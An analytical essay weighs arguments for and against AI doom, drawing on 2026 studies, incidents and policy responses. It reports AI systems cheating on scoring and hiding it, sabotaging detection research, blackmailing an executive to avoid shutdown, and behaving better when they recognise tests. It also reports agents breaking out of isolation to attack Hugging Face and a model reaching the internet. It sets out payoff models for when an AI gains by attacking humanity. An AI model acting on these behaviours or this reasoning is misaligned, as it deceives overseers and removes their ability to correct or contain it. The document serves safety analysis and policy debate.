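Belrose and Pope had made the positive case in an earlier essay, *AI is easy to control*. According to Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

Skeptics of AI doom point out that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person. Developers can read and change every number inside a model, run it through thousands of slightly different situations to see what changes its behaviour, and go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Training directly changes whatever inside the model produced the behaviour, whereas a parent or employer can only reward or punish from outside.

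They also argue that human values are easy for a model to learn. Training text is full of people praising and blaming each other and explaining themselves, so a model should learn what people approve of long before it could overpower a civilisation.

*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* replies that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there". Researchers will probably learn to understand how these systems work eventually, but progress has been slow, and the systems may become dangerous first. Turner's point that an AI may know what people want and still not do it is also a problem for the argument about values.

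*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* fairly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy with evolution, but no testable theory, to support their claim that trained AIs will have alien preferences. Today's models do look much less alien than that claim suggests, since they flatter, cut corners and cover up mistakes much as people do. But their training text also contains a great deal about ambition and revenge, so humanlike motives would not necessarily be safe.

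### AI researchers against ten kinds of misbehaviour

The best recent evidence for the optimists comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of automated researchers, each trying to fix one fault in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, power-seeking, flattery and *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to reward.

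Five AI researchers worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and saw the score. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions. For each test, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new method closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

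The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five tests, which gives uneven progress a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 4% of the gaps would get about 22% instead of 35%. A method that made no progress on one of the tests got zero.

For all ten faults, the best method also beat the original model on a test the AI researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly held up in Petri, an audit in which an AI tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. On the seven faults for which human specialists had proposed methods, the AI researchers did better within an average of 6.4 hours. That comparison favours the AI researchers, because the specialists couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts.

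These results show partial improvement. When Chen and colleagues tested parts of their system in runs on flattery, the full version closed only 23 to 29% of the gap. Improving a model on just one test also did not produce gains that carried over to others. As with the coin, the training had to cover enough different situations.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% for alignment on the Petri audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This is encouraging for the plan of using today's AI to align its successors, though the score covers only the ten faults, and even 72% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

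The AI researchers sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

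The study's method also required a known way to measure each fault. A rare or new kind of misbehaviour has no benchmark, and misbehaviour that appears only after days of work would take far longer than half an hour to test. The study did not check whether the improvements persist after heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Cheating that spreads

Researchers at Anthropic found that such training can also make a model's character worse. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's own training where those cheats worked.

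The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When they asked it to help with research on detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, in half of its answers its private reasoning was about hiding harmful aims. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in place when it worked as an agent.

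Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks worked much better. It still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This is probably because the model had been learning what sort of character it was. If cheating counts as breaking the rules, rewarding it teaches the model to be a rule-breaker.

Both sides can cite this experiment. Training gave the model goals that its makers didn't intend, even though no one was trying to make it malicious, and that is harder for optimists to explain away than a thought experiment about paperclips. But the bad goals came from a specific, detectable cause, and a sentence of instructions removed most of them, which the counting argument wouldn't have led anyone to expect.

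### Models that recognise a test

Good results in safety tests are weaker evidence of safety if a model detects that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test.

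That comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the difference, since the reasoning the model used to decide whether it was being tested may also have affected what it did next. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause more directly. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models to read and apply rules against covert behaviour. After this training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests.

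The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Covert behaviour became rarer when the researchers altered the models' written reasoning to strengthen that suspicion, and more common when they altered it to weaken the suspicion. So part of the improvement probably came from the models getting better at spotting tests. It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain in real work.

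Even the improved rate could be a problem at scale. A million tasks would include 4,000 covert actions if the rate applied to ordinary work, though it probably doesn't, because the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour. That would matter a great deal to a company that relies on agents, but it would be far less serious than an attempt to take over the world.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were taking a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, and that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

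The two writers in Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own will. They argue that training had rewarded undetected cheating, which also taught the agents to hide it. The agents were then given impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured test environment. On this reading, the remedy is better training and better containment.

METR's finding about motive fits this account quite well. The agents were fixated on a test score, as reward hackers are, and the finding contains no evidence that they planned to gain power for its own sake. A patient schemer would also have had good reason not to attract attention by attacking a well-known company during a test.

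But a learned tactic can still be dangerous. If training teaches an agent to get a high score regardless of the rules, and it applies that lesson in a new situation and breaks into another company, training has failed to give it the goals its makers intended. Believers in doom don't need to claim more than that about today's systems. The missing safeguards explain why the agents could do so much damage, but not why they tried to break in.

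Breakthrough Journal also calls the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an instruction not to hack a website. These uses conflict less than the article suggests, since in both cases the model does something its makers don't want. The article is right that people disagree about values, and an AI that served all of humanity's wishes at once is probably impossible. But nobody at OpenAI wanted the model to attack Hugging Face, so disagreement about values doesn't help explain that incident.

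In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI found the fault before release, as optimists would hope. But a leading company with a strong commercial reason to fix the problem evidently hadn't done so in time for the launch, so at least this part of alignment isn't easy yet. The test results don't show that the model had hostile goals, because an overeager assistant would also overstep its instructions.

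### From present models to stronger ones

The better a bad model could fake good behaviour in a test, the less that behaviour reveals. The table shows what Carlsmith's 25% chance that a model is a schemer should become after the model passes a safety audit, assuming that an honest model always passes.

| How often a schemer would give itself away | Chance of scheming after a pass |
|---|---|
| Nine times in ten | 3% |
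| One time in ten | 23% |
| Never | 25% |

Today's models are probably near the top of the table. They often write down their reasoning, and researchers have caught them cheating and planning to hide the cheating. So the fact that released models mostly do what people ask is real evidence against the claim that present methods usually produce determined schemers. It also shows that a system can be very good at mathematics and programming without trying to disempower anyone.

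Present behaviour is a much poorer guide to a system that can recognise every test and keep its plans out of its written reasoning. An audit score for such a system would be weaker evidence than the same score is now, and more audits of the same kind wouldn't help. Better ways to read a model's internal workings could help, because they don't rely on what the model reveals in its output.

Stronger models also get opportunities that weaker ones never had. A model that can't run a company has never had to decide whether to give up control of one, and no test can fully reproduce that choice. Developers can still learn a lot by checking whether each generation behaves as expected from tests on the previous one. If it does, and the gaps in capability between generations stay small, the optimists' case gets stronger with each release. A sudden jump in capability would leave optimists relying on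 evidence from a much weaker system.

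## Whether an AI with hostile goals could defeat humanity, and whether it would gain by trying

Suppose training fails and a powerful AI ends up with goals that people stand in the way of. To destroy humanity, it would still have to be able to win a conflict and expect to gain more from fighting than from peace. Some outcome sceptics think it would probably lose. Others think it could do better by trading with people, even if it might win.

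### When an attack is worth making

An AI that cares only about results, and would keep nothing after a defeat, gains by attacking if

chance of winning × value of winning > value of peace

Suppose an AI values winning at 100, peace at 40 and losing at 0. An attack with a 30% chance of winning is worth 30, so the AI does better to keep the peace. If the chance is 50%, an attack is worth 50, so it does better to fight.

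The rule leaves out the damage that fighting does. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine a war that either side is equally likely to win and that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side could expect to get 40% of the resources by fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gave them more than that. In the example above, the same damage would cut the prize from 100 to 80, so an AI with an even chance of winning would no longer gain anything by attacking.

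The rule also treats peace as safe. An AI that leaves people alone may be deleted by its owner or retrained to have a different goal, and either would defeat its present goal. If it expects an even chance of this, peace is worth only 20, and a 30% chance of winning becomes good enough. An AI that expects to grow stronger has a reason to wait, while one that expects a newer model to replace it next month has a reason to act now, even at poor odds.

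### Intelligence without hands

Many sceptics think an AI would be unlikely to defeat humanity because intelligence is not the same as power. It would also need weapons, factories, money, and people or robots to do physical work. Pinker's point about experiments applies to new weapons too, and testing them could attract attention.

The AI would also depend on people to build and repair the chips, power stations and cooling systems it runs on, so if it killed everyone before robots could do that work, it would soon stop running. Salib and Goldstein think people are still far better than AI at most tasks that involve handling objects in a messy world, such as folding laundry, though they don't expect this advantage to last very long.

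People defending against a hostile AI would have AI too. Vinding's view that one machine cannot outmatch a civilisation of people and machines usefully corrects stories that set a superintelligence against unaided human brains. If a company's newest model turned hostile, it would face last year's models, rival companies' models and everyone who used them.

An AI without a body could still act in the physical world by getting people to act for it. CICERO, a program from Meta, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Salib and Goldstein point out that it plays better than the average human, partly by talking people into alliances that it later breaks. Real plots are harder than a board game with fixed rules, but Diplomacy players expect betrayal, while a worker who accepts an ordinary-looking job from an online client usually doesn't.

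If a hostile AI spread copies of itself across the internet, switching off one data centre wouldn't stop it. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, for the view that a global internet shutdown might be necessary. Hawkins is right that people could shut networks down, but hospitals, banks and the defenders' own AI use the same networks. The more a society relies on AI, the more a shutdown would harm it, and the longer its leaders would probably hesitate.

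A copy of a leading model needs expensive chips to run, and most of those are in large data centres with known owners. Escaping and spreading worldwide would therefore be harder than copying a file, at least while the best models need so much hardware.

These physical limits are a good argument against a sudden victory by an AI that has only its own intelligence, but a much weaker one if people have already given it money, factories and control of weapons. Slow adoption of AI would delay that handover.

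### Why killing everyone is harder than winning

Even an AI that could defeat every army might not be able to kill every person. A disease that killed 99.99% of the more than eight billion people alive would leave over 800,000 survivors. They would live in different places and conditions, and some would probably find ways to adapt.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that extinction needs a separate explanation from severe harm. They describe a sequence in which a dangerous process has effects in the real world, spreads widely, gets past attempts to stop it, becomes a catastrophe for civilisation and then prevents survival or recovery. Each step needs its own evidence, and an AI's high score on a reasoning test is not evidence for any of the later steps.

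They don't give probabilities for the steps. If, for example, each of the five had an even chance of happening once the previous ones had, a dangerous process would get through all five only once in 32 times. But an even chance may be too low for the later steps if the cause is a hostile AI, because an AI that had overcome every attempt to stop it might, unlike a flood or a financial crash, try to stop people recovering.

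The difficulty of causing human extinction is also only a partial answer to the doom argument, because doom includes permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki treat disempowerment as a separate outcome that could happen even if people stayed alive and prosperous. It might not require an attack, since people could hand over control gradually.

An AI that still needed people to run power stations would have a strong reason to keep them alive but almost no reason to keep them free. People who depended on the AI would also harm themselves by resisting it. This mutual dependence makes conquest more likely than extermination, which is some reassurance about extinction but not about disempowerment.

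Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe several ways people might live if such an AI took power. It might leave them to live in something like a wildlife refuge, or govern the world but otherwise let them flourish. People might worship it, as some worship gods today, and not find their lives nightmarish. They might also escape to Mars, or to planets where AI systems break down. The philosophers admit that life in the refuge may not count as survival, because it could severely restrict human autonomy.

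They also doubt that an AI would keep people permanently at subsistence level. If competition for resources led it to take nearly everything, they ask, why wouldn't it take the rest? This is a good question about an AI with no use for people, but one that needs workers would have a reason to leave them enough to live on.

### A balance among many AI systems

If there were several superintelligent AIs with different goals, rather than one system or many copies of it, they might keep each other in check. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested this as a survival story that doesn't fit well into the original four, because aligned AIs, not people, would stop the misaligned ones. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are willing to add it as a fifth.

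They describe a simple model in which many AIs are safer than one. Suppose any superintelligent AI has a 70% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, people have a 70% chance of keeping everything and a 30% chance of losing everything. If there are many, about 70% of them will be aligned. If the AIs bargain instead of fighting and are about equally strong, the aligned ones would secure roughly 70% of the world's resources for people. Most people would rather have 70% of the resources for certain than a 70% chance of all of them.

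Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons why this could fail. The AIs might fight. Misaligned AIs might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around. Making an AI aligned might make it less capable, which would weaken its bargaining position.

The model also assumes that alignment succeeds or fails independently for each AI. Companies train their AIs in similar ways, so one mistake could affect nearly all of them. In the extreme case, there would be a 70% chance that all the AIs were aligned and a 30% chance that none were, so having many would be no safer than having one. Copies of the same AI are even less independent. Salib and Goldstein think that millions of copies with identical goals would act as one decision-maker if they could coordinate.

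Copies don't always act together, however. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face, though more of them joined it. A government that relied on one AI to guard another would need good evidence that the two wouldn't cooperate against it.

### Does conflict lead to destruction?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that powerful AIs would probably come into conflict with people even if the AIs weren't hostile, because the two sides would compete for scarce resources and for control. They also expect companies to train AI workers to help the business succeed, often at other people's expense.

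Some argue that an AI that wanted nothing from humanity would not bring lasting safety, because if it left for space, AI companies would try to build another one they could exploit.

Rory Svarc, a researcher at Arb Research, thinks the philosophers haven't shown that such conflict would destroy anyone. Svarc's commentary in the same journal, *Philosophy of AI*, titled *Defending Alignment*, relies on the comparison with nation-states. Serious conflicts between states are not enough reason by themselves to think that states will destroy humanity. Anyone who claimed they would should describe how, for example by pointing to nuclear weapons and the character of the leaders who control them. Svarc thinks the philosophers offer no such account for AI.

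Like Thorstad, he thinks instrumental convergence is too weak to fill the gap. It would support the doom argument only if, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI could best achieve everything it cared about by seeking power, even when that meant destroying humanity. More capable AIs might have more varied goals, perhaps including a wish to defer to people or avoid violence.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that conflict need not end in destruction, but they think the comparison with states is too reassuring. States keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only if each side can seriously hurt the other. People might have no way to hurt a superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues also think that states themselves pose a serious risk of extinction over the thousands of years they are considering.

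The point about deterrence is strong for a superintelligence but much weaker for their own scenario of millions of AIs of roughly human ability, because those AIs would have a lot to lose. The point about time is correct but would apply to almost any danger. A risk of one in a thousand each year leaves only about a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years, but a 97% chance of surviving the next 30.

Their best answer is that if companies constantly delete AIs, replace them and take everything they produce, even a moderate desire for survival could lead to catastrophe. The chance of disaster then depends on whether the AI wants power and survival, whether people treat it badly, and whether it rebels if both are true. They say this reasoning only has to reduce the probability of alignment by a few percentage points, since it is one consideration among several. That is easier to defend than the claim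 that conflict will destroy humanity. It also identifies something people could change, which is how they treat AIs, but it largely fails to provide the mechanism Svarc asked for.

### The conflict as a prisoner's dilemma

Goldstein had already developed this idea with Salib, the legal scholar who expects AIs to be reluctant to improve themselves. They start from the fact that the law treats an AI as its owner's property. If an AI's goals overlap 40% with its company's, and a replacement's would overlap 80%, the company has a good reason to delete the old AI. The company gets the benefit of the better model, but everyone shares the danger if the old one fights back. Threatening the old AI with punishment wouldn't deter it, because it already expects to be deleted.

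Their model is about AIs with some chance of escaping human control but no certainty of winning. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. These are the payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

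If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. So the AI does better by attacking, whatever people do, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides end up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which each side makes its best move and both dislike the result.

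The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. If a surprise attack brought the attacker only 2,900, because the fighting destroyed so much, neither side would gain by breaking the peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their model shows how people and AIs could end up at war, not that they probably would.

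A law against deleting AIs could give an AI a reason to obey, but the arrangement is fragile. In the paper's example, the company still makes the AI work mostly for the company's benefit but treats it better, and the payoffs become 3,500 for people and 1,500 for the AI. The AI then gains more by obeying than by fighting, which would leave it with 1,000. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be less to share. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so no division of 3,999 could satisfy both.

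The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise. People would have to give something up for every improvement in its treatment, so they would be tempted to reverse those improvements. If they expected AI to become much stronger, they might want to attack while they were still stronger than it.

### How trade could change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Companies already have such rights, though they aren't human and exist mainly to pursue their own interests. The proposal requires only that AIs find it worthwhile to live under the same law as humans, not that they share human values.

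A contract between humans and an AI not to attack each other would be useless, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small deals. An AI could design a vaccine in return for some computing time to spend on its own goal, then make another deal the next week. Each side gives up something it values less than what it gets, so both gain.

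In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. A successful surprise attack is still worth 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 deals, each side has made 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than earlier ones. They say including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000 in total, so the value of peace never reaches that of war.

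The same arithmetic applies to the risk of replacement. An AI that made one deal a day but had an even chance of losing everything within a year could expect only about 1,600 from trade. The right to sue is meant to reduce that risk by making an AI expensive to destroy. So the scheme works only if companies largely stop replacing models against their will, a far bigger change than letting an AI open a bank account.

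Peace also depends on trust, because a side that expects to be attacked does better to attack, even if it would gain more from peace than from a surprise attack. If trade is worth 5,001, the AI should attack once it thinks the chance that people will attack is above about 0.1%. If trade is worth 10,000, it should attack only if it thinks that chance is above 83%. For peace to hold, the gains from trade therefore have to be much larger than the gains from attack. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by showing AIs that people intend to cooperate.

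They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. A review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But all this evidence concerns groups of humans, who need food, sleep and other people.

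### When trade stops protecting people

Trade protects people only while they have something to offer or enough power to enforce the law. Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal would fail if people had nothing the AI wanted, but they think that could take much longer to happen than most people expect.

Their reason is comparative advantage, the economic principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. Alice, a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour, could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so it could spend all its computing power on primes.

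Whether an AI would gain by attacking humanity depends on what it is short of. If it is short of chips, it can hire people without giving up much of what it lacks, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, every person it keeps alive uses energy it could have used to find primes. Salib and Goldstein say it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would solve the energy problem, perhaps by inventing working fusion reactors, and then run short of chips instead.

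Comparative advantage also explains why the AI would rather trade with people than ignore them, but it doesn't show that trade is better for the AI than taking everything they own. If trade raised the value of peace from 40 to 60 in the earlier example, where the prize was 100, an AI with an even chance of winning a war would now choose peace. But an AI with a 95% chance of winning a war that destroyed only a tenth of the prize would still expect more from attacking, about 86.

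Salib and Goldstein reply that such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful. It would need weapons that took few resources to make, killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and worked too fast for people to destroy their own resources in revenge. The AI would need such weapons to fight a war with almost no losses, but it would still gain from war if it lost less by fighting than by going without what people own.

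A weaker group can also lose everything even when it is useful. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. They use it to show why AIs would need protection from people, but people might one day be in the merchants' position. The Inquisition kept the money, even though the persecution badly damaged Portugal's trade and left the country as a whole worse off. A model with only two players, "people" and "AI", leaves out cases in which one faction gains from an attack that harms its own side.

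The proposal could even help an AI win, because property rights would let it buy computing power, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withdraw the rights from any AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous. They would also give AIs no right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private. These conditions are sensible, but people would need enough control over the AI to enforce them.

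The proposal is most useful for AIs too strong to control reliably but too weak to defeat humanity easily. People can switch off a weaker misaligned AI, and the law would not protect them from a stronger one. Salib and Goldstein expect most AIs in the short and medium term to fall in this range. If the growth sceptics are right about the speed of progress, that period could last for decades, long enough for courts and habits of trade to develop. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a year or two, there might not be time to pass the law.

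## Whether people would notice the danger and act in time

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, and many outcome sceptics expect the same of AI. They argue that if capabilities rise step by step, weaker systems will go wrong before stronger ones, and people will repair, restrict or stop building them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody could learn from the failure of a superintelligence, because the first such failure would kill everyone.

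The argument that people would notice the danger and correct it in time depends on four assumptions. Failures must come while AI is still weak enough for people to survive them. People must notice the failures and blame the AI, not just a careless operator, and their response must last. The first assumption would be false if AI's abilities jumped suddenly, and the second would be false if an AI hid its failures.

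Repairing AI systems is enough, without a ban, if the repairs also work on the next, stronger generation. Otherwise, people would have to stop development, which is much harder.

### A ban that would have to last

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what it would take for a ban on AI to protect humanity for thousands of years. Governments could allow today's systems and forbid anything stronger, but the line between them would be fuzzy. They could forbid machine learning altogether, or even outlaw programming languages. They might enforce the ban by treaty, as with chemical weapons, or by monitoring the scarce chips that large models need.

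Any such ban faces three obstacles. People disagree about whether AI threatens their existence. Companies and governments would have to give up large gains, and this gets harder as the economy comes to depend on AI. Developers are also in a race, so each one gets the reward for going ahead but bears only part of the risk, and a country that stops still faces the danger its rivals create.

The three philosophers see three ways past these obstacles. Humanity might reflect on the danger and agree to stop, as it did with chattel slavery, or leaders might ban AI to protect their own power. AI systems might persuade people to stop, which is how Salib thinks a halt could happen. Or accidents might frighten people into stopping.

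The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a reason to doubt that reflection would be enough. Cautious politicians often appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly that nobody should choose a policy with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. But whether the principle rules out a policy depends on how many decisions they consider together. If each new model adds a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, a regulator might reasonably approve any one of them, and none would stand out as the one to refuse. Yet a hundred such approvals add up to a risk of about 9.5%.

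### How bad an accident would have to be

Small accidents are likely but persuade few people. An accident that killed half of humanity would surely persuade the survivors, but it is much less likely to happen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances over the next few decades are these:

| Size of accident | Chance that it happens | Chance that it leads to a ban | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
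| Small | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Very large | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |

On these numbers, the chance that any accident leads to a ban is only about 6%, and most of that comes from medium-sized accidents. Nobody knows the real figures, but sceptics who rely on warnings need those in the middle row to be much higher.

Cappelen and his co-authors add that a large accident will prompt action only if AI clearly caused it and no obvious small change would have prevented it. Otherwise people will blame an operator, or fix the fault and carry on.

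Their precedents are mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island injured nobody, yet they say no American company has built a nuclear power plant from scratch since. (Companies have added reactors to existing plants, and China has built dozens.) Cars kill more than a million people a year, but there is no prospect of a ban. Aeroplanes could replace airships, and coal and gas could replace nuclear power. Advanced AI has no obvious substitute, so giving it up would mean losing more.

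Good safety work can also prevent the accidents that would have warned people. Cappelen and his co-authors imagine a safeguard that stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody panics, development continues, and a later system gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. They want safety researchers to prepare to use accidents and near misses to build support for a ban, though they don't conclude that engineers should let accidents happen. Vredenburgh points out that a regulator who deliberately left safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using the victims as a means to an end.

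### What companies and governments did in 2026

Most of the premises held for the July attack on Hugging Face. It came early, hurt nobody, did little economic damage and became public quickly. People disagreed about how much to blame the AI, because OpenAI had also secured its test environment poorly.

Some people inside the industry were already worried. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published that month, was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, because no such tools exist, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

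OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer after finding that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that outside testers then found that Astra recognised about half of their tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. It says the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

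In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October.

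OpenAI noticed the failures, accepted the drawbacks of stopping and improved its defences. This ordinary correction of mistakes supports the sceptics' case. But both pauses ended within weeks, and the first ended with a release that the testers could not vouch for.

Amodei's change of mind is also evidence that warnings work. In an April 2024 interview that Cappelen and his co-authors quote, he said "We don’t have clear and present danger", only a line on a graph. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on the industry to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

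He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries coordinate on common limits and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised to match that commitment.

That step has lasted, though in a weaker form at OpenAI. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic much like an employee's since mid-October. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from the reports, but not unfavourable findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of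 the employee-level access that Altman promised.

Governments did less. In September several AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary. The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and hold further talks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI permanently. In Punto Informatico's view, the new Democratic majority makes an AI law more likely, though President Trump could veto it.

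### How much anyone has slowed down

On 30 November Anthropic announced the most substantial slowdown so far. It had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also barred each new frontier model for 14 days from helping to develop later ones, except in safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, adds that Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

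Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is substantial for a company in a race, but it gives society little time to prepare. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling.

The 14-day wait is weaker still. If a company finished a new frontier model every three months, each model could help with research for about 77 of the 91 days it was the newest. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. With a 90-day wait, nearly all the research would have to rely on the previous model, which would slow the loop considerably more.

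In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also says that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". His plan is therefore meant to allow correction during development. The ban Cappelen and his co-authors describe would go much further.

Meanwhile, progress continued. In an assessment under way when Amodei first called for a slowdown, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

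So the measures that let outsiders watch have lasted better than the ones that slow anything down. This is roughly what one would expect after a small accident, given the trade-off between an accident's size and its power to persuade. It is too early to call the response a failure, because Congress rarely passes a major law within five months of an event. But if Amodei's fear about the next six to twelve months is justified, the normal pace of politics is too slow.

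### Who would slow down first

A company that holds back a model for a week gives its rivals a week to win customers, investors and researchers. 80,000 Hours cites OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, which allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but public opinion doesn't change any company's incentives until it leads to a law.

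Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, who runs it, called for the race to slow down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic tries to stay ahead so that rivals will copy its safety practices, but that this also pushes them to build superintelligence faster.

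Any agreement would also need a way to measure progress. In November Pachocki proposed that companies stop at an agreed level of *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, until they can monitor their models properly. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that he did not name a first threshold and that no binding deal exists. He concedes that better reasoning can raise a model's abilities without changing its perplexity. This gap is serious because companies now get much of their progress from training models to reason.

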